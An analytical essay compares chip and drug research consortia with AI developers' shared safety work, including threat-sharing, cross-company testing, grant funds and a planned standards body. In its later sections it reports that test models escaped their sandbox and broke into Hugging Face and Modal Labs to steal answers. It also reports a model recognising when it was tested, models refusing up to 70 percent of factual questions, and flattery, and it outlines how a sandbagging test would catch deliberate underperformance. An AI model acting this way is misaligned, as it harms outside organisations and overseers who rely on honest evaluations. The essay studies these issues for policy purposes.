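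The simplest comparison favors company research over open research. *Identification of SARS-CoV-2 Mpro inhibitors through deep reinforcement learning* notes that two drugs against the Moonshot's target won approval in 2021 and 2022, and both came from companies. But Pfizer, which made the first, had a big head start because its chemists had designed molecules against a closely related virus in 2003. It could also pay for large trials immediately.

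The second drug, Shionogi's ensitrelvir, is better evidence for openness. The Moonshot's scientists say Shionogi developed it partly using structures they had published. If so, the project contributed to a drug it did not develop itself, and counting only the drugs an open project develops will underestimate its value. But it is very difficult to measure how much time the published data saved others.

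Money seems to affect the speed of drug development more than secrecy or openness does. Regulators approved bedaquiline 8 years after the first publication showing that it worked on TB bacteria, and pretomanid 19 years after, according to *Addressing challenges along the 'access cascade' for new TB regimens*. For HIV and hepatitis C drugs, this took 1.6 to 4.7 years. Companies developed most of those drugs privately, for markets worth billions.

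TB trials are also slow because doctors have to treat patients for months and then wait to see whether the disease returns, which sharing can't change. Openness probably saves the most time earlier, when many laboratories can run cheap tests and avoid repeating failures that others have shared. The Treatment Action Group, an American organisation that campaigns for TB and HIV research, said in October 2026 that new TB drugs were advancing faster than ever. The Accelerator may deserve some credit, as may European trial networks and companies developing new drugs separately.

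### Who pays for the last stages

After Phase 2, a treatment usually needs a Phase 3 trial with hundreds or thousands of patients, then a manufacturer. *Addressing challenges along the 'access cascade'* describes funding for these trials as uncertain. An ordinary company would borrow against future sales, but a TB developer mostly has to ask governments and charities for money.

TB research was underfunded even before the recent cuts. In 2023 it received about $1.2 billion, 24 percent of the $5 billion a year that countries had agreed to aim for, according to Treatment Action Group's *TB R&D funding billions short and reliant on a few major donors* (2024). The US government was the largest donor.

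From January 2025 the Trump administration cut or suspended much of this support. An executive order stopped American aid to South Africa, where many TB trials take place, and the NIH paused payments that its grant holders passed on to foreign partners. The WHO (2025) reported that at least 20 TB trials in South Africa were at risk. The NIH later lifted its hold on some grants, but McKenna reported in August that several studies in children had not resumed.

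One of them was testing the dose of pretomanid for children. It had enrolled 27 of the at least 36 children it needed when it stopped in May 2025. Adults and adolescents with resistant TB can take a six-month treatment that includes pretomanid, but doctors can't safely give it to younger children without knowing the right dose. Another study, of delamanid, followed children for 30 weeks instead of 90. It still produced useful results on dosing, but not the planned data on long-term safety.

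Work that was already funded kept producing results in 2026. In June, South African and American researchers published a successful trial of a six-month treatment for resistant TB. GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) warned that such trials could become rare because the US government had sharply cut the budget of the institution that funded this one. In November, researchers reported that a four-month drug combination worked as well as the usual six-month treatment for ordinary TB, in a trial conducted by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

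European money has become more important as a result. PARADIGM4TB, a project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, plans to enrol 2,500 people and compare many drug combinations at once. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up* (2026) reports that two of them are moving to the trial's next stage, one containing a new GSK drug and the other a drug from the University of Munich. The TB Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* says the organisation is also preparing a Phase 3 trial of a shorter treatment.

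## Why the precompetitive boundary moves as an industry matures

American chipmakers first tried to share manufacturing methods, which were close to their products, but soon limited their joint work to machines, suppliers and standards. Drug companies first shared gene data, which was years away from any medicine, and gradually began sharing work closer to the drugs they sell.

| Period | Shared by chip companies | Shared by drug companies |
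|---|---|---|
| 1976–1986 | Research on lithography machines and silicon in Japan, university research in the United States | Little |
| 1987–1995 | A common production line, then tests and improvements of suppliers' machines | Gene sequences, paid for by Merck alone |
| 1996–2009 | Standards for larger wafers, the international roadmap, research at imec | A map of genetic differences, protein structures, safety tests |
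| 2010–2019 | Research on imec's pilot line, while SEMATECH and the roadmap ended | Chemical probes, trial templates, some old trial data |
| 2020–2026 | Pilot lines with heavy public funding | Data on which molecules bind to proteins, models trained on private data |

The contrast comes partly from where each industry started. SEMATECH's founders began by sharing the methods they competed on, so they could only share less over time. Drug companies had plenty of room to share more, and some of them looked to the chip industry for ideas. *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid, 2010) cites chipmakers as an example of successful collaboration on standards and applied science.

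Shared pilot lines did not reverse SEMATECH's retreat, since chipmakers still keep their own processes private.

### Competitive advantage moves elsewhere

A company can share knowledge without losing revenue once it earns its money from something else. *Cui Bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) argues that sharing is easier when a company's knowledge is modular, so that it can reveal one part without exposing the rest. For example, IBM gave away the core of Eclipse, a program for writing software. Many companies stopped developing similar tools and adapted Eclipse instead, which gave IBM more users to sell other products to.

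SEMATECH's machine tests fit this explanation well, because they revealed neither a company's circuit designs nor the way it linked its machines into a complete process. Semiconductor Digest identified these as the sources of market advantage at a time when a chip factory cost nearly $2 billion.

But companies sometimes share things that still set them apart. Makers of computer components, such as processors and data cards, also write drivers, the software that lets an operating system control the component, and they traditionally kept this code secret. Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy (2014), in *The emergence of openness*, interviewed eight of these makers and eight of their customers, then surveyed the industry. They found that makers started to publish their drivers because customers were switching to Linux, an operating system whose code is public, and expected the same of the drivers. Makers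 had previously told customers that other companies' intellectual property prevented this, which was partly an excuse. In this case customers moved the boundary first, and makers later also began to compete on openness.

### Projects outgrow a single company

The change to larger silicon wafers is the best example of rivals cooperating because of cost. Intel led the industry's change from 100-millimetre to 150-millimetre wafers, and IBM led the next one, to 200 millimetres. Each paid for test wafers, subsidised the new machines and promised to buy them. Both companies told Ham and colleagues that going first had cost them more than it was worth. Intel's first 150-millimetre factory took two years longer than expected to reach full production.

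Developing machines for 200-millimetre wafers had cost the industry about $1 billion. The estimate for 300-millimetre machines was more than $10 billion, and this time no company wanted to lead. Twenty-three of the world's 25 largest chipmakers joined one of two consortia, a SEMATECH subsidiary or a Japanese group called Selete.

However, the members shared little of that cost. SEMATECH's group had about $24 million a year and Selete planned to spend $280 million over five years. Together that comes to about 4 percent of $10 billion, and the chipmakers left most of the rest to their suppliers. Their shared decisions mattered more. Factories had used ten systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers between machines, and the consortia agreed to accept only two for the new size.

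Rising costs don't always lead to more sharing. A chip factory cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and $1 billion by 1998, and an advanced one now costs $10 billion to $20 billion, according to ICLE, a policy institute. Yet Intel, Samsung and TSMC left SEMATECH in 2015. The companies had also grown, so cost matters mainly relative to what one company can afford and expects to earn.

Drug companies also share partly to save money. "Competition is great as long as you have enough funds to duplicate" work, one speaker said in BioWorld's *Faster information, leaner times make sharing look attractive*. But they usually pay for the large final trials alone, even though these are among the most expensive steps. In the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly said that if companies jointly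 showed that a drug worked in patients, it would immediately become generic, and nobody would pay for the final trials. High costs can therefore keep work private, because a company needs exclusive rights to recover them.

### Suppliers serve the whole industry

In the 1970s, a few large chip companies both designed and manufactured their chips, using proprietary methods. *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2021) traces how a new technical interface helped change this structure and shows that DARPA had an interest in promoting it. *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology* (Langlois) describes a similar change among equipment makers, which began to build some machines from modules with standard connections, like the parts of a stereo system, so that different firms could reuse their particular skills.

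*Capabilities, Transaction Costs, and Evolution* offers a general theory of such changes. Industries tend to split into specialised firms when some companies are better at one stage of production and others at another. These companies can then gain by trading with each other, which gives them a reason to make trade easier.

Once a supplier sells the same machine to everyone, a chipmaker that pays to improve it also helps its rivals, so it has reason to ask them to share the cost. SEMATECH's members tried to get improved machines a year before other chipmakers, but gave this up because the suppliers needed other customers.

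Chipmakers wanted their specialised suppliers to survive. The genomics firms of the 1990s also specialised and sold to a whole industry, but drug companies feared depending on them and funded free alternatives to their data.

### Mergers leave fewer partners

When SEMATECH was nearly twenty years old, its strategist Randy Goodall said its model had withstood "rampant consolidations", according to Silicon Semiconductor. Within about ten years, its largest members had left and the consortium had closed.

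Mergers can have this effect even if the research stays as useful as before. Suppose again that a project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five companies. If four of them merge and the new company values the results at 120, it can pay for the project alone and keep the results.

Drug companies merged too, but kept finding new things to share. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, both founders of the SNP Consortium, combined in 2000 to form GSK, whose scientists then proposed pooling work on protein structures. This may be because many large drug companies remained, whereas only three or four companies still made the most advanced chips. The cases don't show how many members a consortium needs to keep finding new things to share.

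### A common threat appears or fades

SEMATECH began in what Flamm and Wang call a "perceived crisis", when American chipmakers were losing to Japanese ones. Alexy and colleagues predict that companies will reveal more when a rival technology threatens to replace theirs. Netscape, for instance, published much of its web browser's code when Microsoft was driving it out of the market. Sharon Terry, head of the patient organisation Genetic Alliance, told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that it would take a crisis to change how companies and universities develop drugs.

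After American companies regained the lead in the mid-1990s, SEMATECH's members brought in European, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, which suggests that more than the Japanese threat had held the consortium together. The old rivalry still affected who could join. Ham and colleagues note that the international subsidiary had no Japanese members, and that its foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the years of federal funding.

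Companies can also face the same threat without finding a common answer. By the early 2000s, engineers were warning that they could not keep shrinking silicon transistors indefinitely. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) describes how the industry and government agencies created the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to look for a replacement. They had not found one by 2017. A replacement made from a new material could also have reduced the value of the skills many companies had built up around silicon.

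### Regulators ask for common evidence

The drug companies' joint work on kidney markers fits this explanation. But regulators don't always encourage companies to share more than they must.

In the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, a large American medical testing company, said that testing laboratories use the same terminology and many of the same reference samples, often because governments require it. Yet LabCorp had rarely, if ever, started a collaboration voluntarily. The laboratories often use the same technology, so their procedures distinguish them. Eisenberg saw no problem with sharing much of this information but expected LabCorp's legal department to disagree.

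Chipmakers wrote their roadmap without any regulator asking for it, so precompetitive cooperation does not require a regulator. Having a regulator does not guarantee cooperation either, though in pharmaceuticals regulators can make shared evidence much more valuable.

### Changes that begin inside a consortium

A consortium's own scientists can also shift the boundary, although these explanations assume that companies decide where it should be. The Structural Genomics Consortium originally worked only on protein structures. Its scientists collected small molecules because these can hold a protein steady and make it easier to crystallise. Susanne Müller-Knapp, who coordinates the consortium's work in Frankfurt, told ASBMB that the scientists gradually noticed which proteins had no suitable molecule. The consortium's move to chemical probes grew partly out of this work.

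The consortium's leaders had less success in extending the work to trials in patients, although *The Precompetitive Space* (Norman, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) describes a meeting in Toronto where companies, governments and patient groups started such a plan. The scientists could extend the research as long as it remained a tool for other people's projects, but a successful trial would have raised Eck's question of who pays for the next trial.

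### How to tell that a topic has become shareable

Nobody has tested which signs reliably show that work has become precompetitive, but these cases suggest what a company should look for. The best sign is probably that being first no longer pays. Intel and IBM could each compare what they had spent on leading a change in wafer size with what they had earned from it, and both decided not to lead another.

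A company's patent lawyers may be among the first to notice that the precompetitive boundary is moving. Aidan Power of Pfizer told the Institute of Medicine that the company used to patent everything but could no longer afford to. A few years earlier, Pfizer would have considered all its chemistry competitive, but now some of it seemed open to discussion. A company that is no longer willing to pay to protect a type of result should ask whether its rivals have stopped too.

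It also helps if the company can separate the result from the rest of its work. Before sharing a machine test, for example, a chipmaker could ask one of its own engineers what the report reveals about the full process. Requests from customers or regulators for common code or evidence are another good sign, because they make sharing valuable even to a reluctant company.

Managers' willingness to share is a less reliable guide. In *Selective revealing for building ecosystems*, Neudert, Kreutzer and Burmeister-Lamp analysed 640 decisions managers made in an experiment. The managers were more willing to reveal information when the goal was a radical innovation and when the other established companies had diverse knowledge. The first preference fits the evidence that Japanese consortia did better at basic research. The second is harder to reconcile with their record, since they produced more patents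 when their members had similar technology.

### How to tell that a topic has stopped being shareable

A company should be more careful about what it shares as its rivals get better at using it. In *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth simulated companies that copy one another. The better the imitators could copy the knowledge and predict how it would affect their own performance, the more likely they were to overtake the company that revealed it. But revealing always helped in some situations, so a company with capable rivals should reassess what it shares rather than automatically stop sharing.

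The people a member sends to a consortium can also indicate whether the boundary has moved. William Spencer of SEMATECH told the Institute of Medicine that a consortium needs its members' best people. A member that starts sending people it can easily spare may have lost interest, or it may now consider the topic too valuable to discuss. The second explanation is more likely if the member is also running a private project on the same subject, as some members of Japanese consortia did.

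Members may also start to want different results, as chipmakers did in the roadmap's last years. A shared target is then less useful to each of them, even if none has secrets to protect.

Companies have to judge these signs early, because a consortium takes time to organise. Power said two drug-industry consortia had each taken at least 18 months to start. The 300-millimetre groups formed quickly, but chipmakers soon found ways to get more out of 200-millimetre wafers and then cut their investment in a downturn. By then some suppliers had spent $25 million or more on each new machine.

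## What rival AI developers already share on safety, 2023–2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, which now include Amazon and Meta. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, lists research for the Forum to coordinate, including scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its answers from its internal calculations.

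Only companies that develop and deploy frontier models can join. The founders defined these as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes every existing model. In practice, all six members are large American companies.

### Warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the companies could share.

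For example, one company may discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. The same wording often works on rival models, so a warning helps every member without revealing any member's training methods. The three categories do not include methods for training a model to be more honest.

Only members of the agreement receive the information. They have a reason for secrecy that the chip and drug consortia mostly lacked, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers.

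By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether some members contributed much less than others. It planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers without the owner's permission. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that the copies gain the original's abilities but not its safeguards. This is a safety concern, but the companies would want to stop the copying anyway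 because it helps Chinese competitors. Foreign competition probably makes cooperation easier here, as it did for SEMATECH.

### Common tests, and one exchange of models

In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, including the leading developers. The consortium worked on guidelines for testing AI models and managing their risks, which members could discuss without revealing much about their own systems. Developers also deal with the institute, since renamed, through separate voluntary channels, so a company can show the government something it would not show a rival.

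OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters on their models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. They published their findings that August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

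Anthropic looked for other problems, including flattery, help with misuse and attempts to avoid being shut down. It found that overall, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

These results are useful for finding blind spots, but they don't rank the two companies, because each chose its own tests and knew its own models better. The exercise resembles the drug companies' work on kidney markers, in which one company's test became more credible when others repeated it. OpenAI and Anthropic each paid for their own work and gave each other access to models that were already public, but didn't share the models' weights or training methods.

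### Grants for outside researchers

The Forum's founders and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent researchers. By June 2026 the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, according to Meserole, whereas SEMATECH typically spent $10 million in less than three weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a larger fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It began with £15 million, and its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and several charities. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. Amazon also provides computing time.

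The Alignment Project is the closest rival developers have come to a common budget for alignment research. It works much like the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the chipmakers' fund for university research. Outside researchers do the work, so the companies have few secrets to argue about. But much alignment research requires access to the companies' newest models, which these researchers may not have.

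### A call for tools to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

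The statement identified a good subject for a research programme but did not set up the programme itself. If researchers found a reliable way to check that a company was not secretly training a more powerful model, rivals would have little reason to keep the method private. No company would gain much from being the only one able to prove that it had slowed down.

Shortly before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so a warning shared only among members would not have reached it.

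Reporting an incident like this differs from the voluntary exchanges the Forum organises. Frontier Model Forum (2026) says voluntary sharing with governments can be informal and depend on mutual agreement. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September by OpenAI's policy chief (Lehane, 2026), called for a stricter rule in cases like the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to notify the affected organisation promptly if their models got past its security and accessed or damaged protected systems.

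### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three were discussing a standards body based on a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money to pay for expert staff and large amounts of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

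The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but decided to go ahead without federal oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and certifying outside auditors. This plan would require less pooled computing power than Hassabis's proposal if the auditors and companies ran the tests themselves.

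The AI companies are modeling their authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. The law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. But the AI companies have not said what their authority could do to a developer that broke its rules, or how it could make a developer join.

The reported founders do not include the other three Forum members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Canadian developer Cohere or any Chinese company. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the real dispute was over who would write the rules.

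The founders have not published any rules, so nobody can yet show that the rules would favour them, but the worry is reasonable. A $5 million test would be a small expense for Google and a large one for a start-up, much as SEMATECH's minimum dues kept small chipmakers out. Lehane responds that frontier safety requirements should apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. That would spare small companies the cost but would not give them a say in standards that might apply to them later.

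*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027, so they may have to choose their first auditors before it can certify any.

### Pledges and other standards work

On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

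Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles are general commitments to develop AI responsibly.

Two other efforts may produce more practical results. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on technical methods that could later become formal standards. The institute does not intend to make the methods compulsory. The Appia Foundation plans to turn existing standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can use, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Its specifications will be open, so companies outside the leading group could use them.

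### No joint laboratory yet

The companies' cooperation falls into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Main examples | What companies share | What they keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | The 2024 US consortium, the planned Standards Authority | Methods for testing models and managing risks | Models and training methods |
| Testing | The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Access to released models, and the findings | Model weights and unreleased models |
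| Threat and incident reports | The Forum's agreement, the Paris Call | Jailbreaks, attacks, dangerous abilities and serious incidents | Most details of their own systems |
| Research | The AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project | Money and some computing time | Their own researchers' time |

As of early December 2026, none of these bodies runs joint alignment research with staff or computing power pooled from rival developers. The 2025 exercise involved the companies' own researchers, but each team worked separately. The Alignment Project pools money but gives it to outsiders. The Forum's founders listed scalable oversight as a subject for coordinated research in 2023, but the Forum's main joint achievement so far is a channel for warnings. SEMATECH also retreated from its original plan when its members would not share their manufacturing methods, but it kept a common laboratory and hundreds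 of staff.

### What antitrust law allows

Lawyers disagree about how far American antitrust law permits this cooperation, partly because the companies are discussing both joint research and limits on releases. If three developers build a test for deception together and share the results, courts would judge that joint research by its actual effects on competition under the 1984 Act. The Act would not protect a further agreement among the three not to release a better model before June, which would limit what customers can buy.

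The second case, an agreed slowdown, is harder. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether the law should treat it as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection.

Lehane said OpenAI did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, and cited airlines as a precedent. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace "are legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Both can be right if Lehane meant standards and Amodei meant a slowdown. Miller, a practising lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

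In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The alleged slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

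Public support for a slowdown from several executives is fairly weak evidence that their companies agreed to one. The suit is also about the pace of development, not joint research. Still, it could make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting with rivals.

Legal uncertainty was already a problem, as Felstead had warned. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that companies were unsure what they could share, even about the copying of their models. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on export controls as well as antitrust, since both may apply to information about a dangerous capability.

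AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks instead.

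Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. It would mainly protect the kind of warnings that Forum members already exchange. Its supporters got it into the annual defence bill, though in September it seemed unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

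The 1984 Act's limit on damages now covers standards organisations but not their member companies, so the planned Standards Authority could qualify for it while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed to triple damages. To qualify, the authority would have to be open and balance the interests of those affected, which would be easier to show if companies such as Cohere had a real say in its rules.

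## How each consortium model would work for alignment research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "sandbagging" to mean a model understating its harmful abilities, and lists tests that still work on such a model among the most urgent needs. Suppose researchers find such a test.

In the imagined test, a model answers 200 hard chemistry questions and gets 40 percent right. Researchers then train it briefly on 50 correct answers to other questions, too few to teach it much chemistry, and repeat the test. If the score jumps to 75 percent, the model could probably already do the chemistry and was deliberately underperforming. If it rises only to 42 percent, the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

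Companies could share a test's method, its questions and each model's scores separately. The method is a few pages of instructions. The questions must stay out of training data, or a model could learn the answers. The scores could embarrass a developer or delay a product.

### One test under four charters

| Charter | Who pays | Who sees the test, and when | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Developers, according to size, perhaps with matching public money | Members at once, outsiders later if at all | Any member, after two years' notice |
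| Structural Genomics Consortium | Companies, governments and charities | Everyone, as soon as it works | Any funder, when its funding period ends, without losing access |
| European medicines partnership | Developers in staff time and computing power, the public for universities | Project partners at once, others by negotiation | Any partner, on terms the project has negotiated |
| Brokered pooling | Developers, through fees to a neutral body | Developers get the method, the broker gets the scores | Any developer, although it will already know the method |

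Under SEMATECH's charter, developers would lend staff to a shared laboratory. If an Anthropic engineer on loan invented the test, Anthropic would own any patent and the other members could use it free of charge. The long notice period for leaving the consortium would protect the budget.

The first problem would probably be getting access to models. The laboratory would need models that might sandbag, most importantly those its members have not yet released. SEMATECH's members would not show each other their manufacturing processes, and AI developers have at least as much reason to hide an unreleased model, so the laboratory would probably end up testing models already on sale. Giving members early access would also be riskier than it was for chips. A chipmaker that had to wait a year for a better machine lost money, but a developer without the sandbagging test might release a dangerous model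 that harms members too.

If an alignment consortium adopted the Structural Genomics Consortium's charter, each funder could nominate behaviours to test for, and the scientists would publish every test without patenting it. Britain's Alignment Project already has a similar mix of funders, which now includes an Australian government body, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

Under this consortium model, the test would fail first, because published questions soon end up in training data and an AI model may learn to recognise the test. A protein's shape, by contrast, doesn't change when scientists publish it. The consortium could publish the method and withhold the questions, but somebody would then have to guard them and decide who may use them. This would depart somewhat from the original charter.

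The European charter could handle this more easily, because partners can negotiate different terms for each part. A university that invented the test would own it, and the other partners could use it within the project. A company that wanted to sell testing services based on it would need a licence.

The negotiations would probably be the first part to fail. If the university finds that a developer's newest model is sandbagging and wants to publish the result, the developer may demand a veto, as GSK did over data from an antibiotic trial. Six months of argument could make the finding obsolete. Computing time would also be hard to value. If a developer contributes time that has a list price of $10 million but costs it only $4 million to provide, the public might match the larger figure.

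In the brokered version, a neutral body sends the test to each developer, which runs it on its own models and returns only the scores. The developers could also use federated learning to train a shared detector on examples of sandbagging that each keeps private. This would be easier if the detector read models' answers rather than their internal calculations, which differ between models.

An alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would do something similar for security incidents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would collect reports, warn affected organisations and publish recommendations based on patterns across incidents.

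With a broker, trust in the scores would fail first. A developer that reports a false score loses nothing unless someone checks, whereas a company that sent bad data to MELLODDY, the drug companies' federated project, would have damaged a model it wanted to use. The small number of developers also makes it hard to keep scores anonymous. Suppose the broker announces that three models' scores rose by an average of 10 points after the extra training. If Company A knows that its own model's score rose by 4 points, and its tests of Company B's released model show a rise of 2, it can work out that Company C's rose by 24.

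An outside evaluator working inside each company could solve part of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed giving evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, ABC News reported. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators could run the sandbagging test on an unreleased model without showing it to any rival. They would still need permission to share enough for other developers to learn from the result.

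### Where the comparison with chips and drugs holds

A failure at one AI developer can harm the others, which gives them a reason to share that chipmakers mostly lacked. If Intel spoiled its wafers, its competitors gained customers. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* argues that a few well-known AI incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to deny everyone the technology's benefits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident.

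Joint safety research may also be a relatively low-risk way for rivals to start cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes it as having "low exposure and low advantage", meaning that a company loses little if its partner stops cooperating, and the partner gains little by stopping. Public joint projects also let companies see who is working on what, so they have less reason to assume the worst.

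Drug companies checked biomarkers on rats with known kidney damage. AI developers could check a sandbagging test in a similar way, by training some models to underperform on purpose and seeing whether the test identified them. They could use old models, just as the drug companies could use old drugs, and the test would be more credible if it worked on models from several companies.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows why this would help. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a very difficult task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That would be an excellent result if Astra behaved the same way outside the test. But according to Transformer, Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra,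 found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that this made its own tests much less informative. Kidney studies on rats don't have this problem, because the rats don't know they are being tested. Other developers could at least try OpenAI's test on their own models and look for clues that reveal it is a test.

Shared evidence could also satisfy regulators. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and Felstead notes that such rules may push companies to collaborate. If regulators accepted one sandbagging test for every developer, as drug regulators accept a biomarker for every company's drugs, developers would have a good reason to share the cost of checking it.

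### Where it breaks down

Some alignment methods make products better, and the imagined test may be one of them. If 50 examples are enough to raise a model's score from 40 to 75 percent, the developer can get better work out of the model with little data. A company might share the method for dangerous chemistry but keep its use on programming secret, because customers pay for programming. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread "dual use technologies", which can do harm as well as good.

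Researchers also need access to developers' private models for many of the most important findings. Felstead suggests that developers could build a model together for safety tests. This model would help researchers check whether a method works at all, but one that rivals were willing to share would probably be weaker than their newest private models. A test that works on the weaker model might fail on a more capable one.

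There are few leading AI developers. SEMATECH began with fourteen members and the SNP Consortium with ten drug companies, while only three companies are founding the planned AI standards body. If one of three equal members leaves, the other two must each pay 50% more to keep the budget the same. Each of the largest developers could afford to build the sandbagging test alone, so saving money is a weak reason for them to join.

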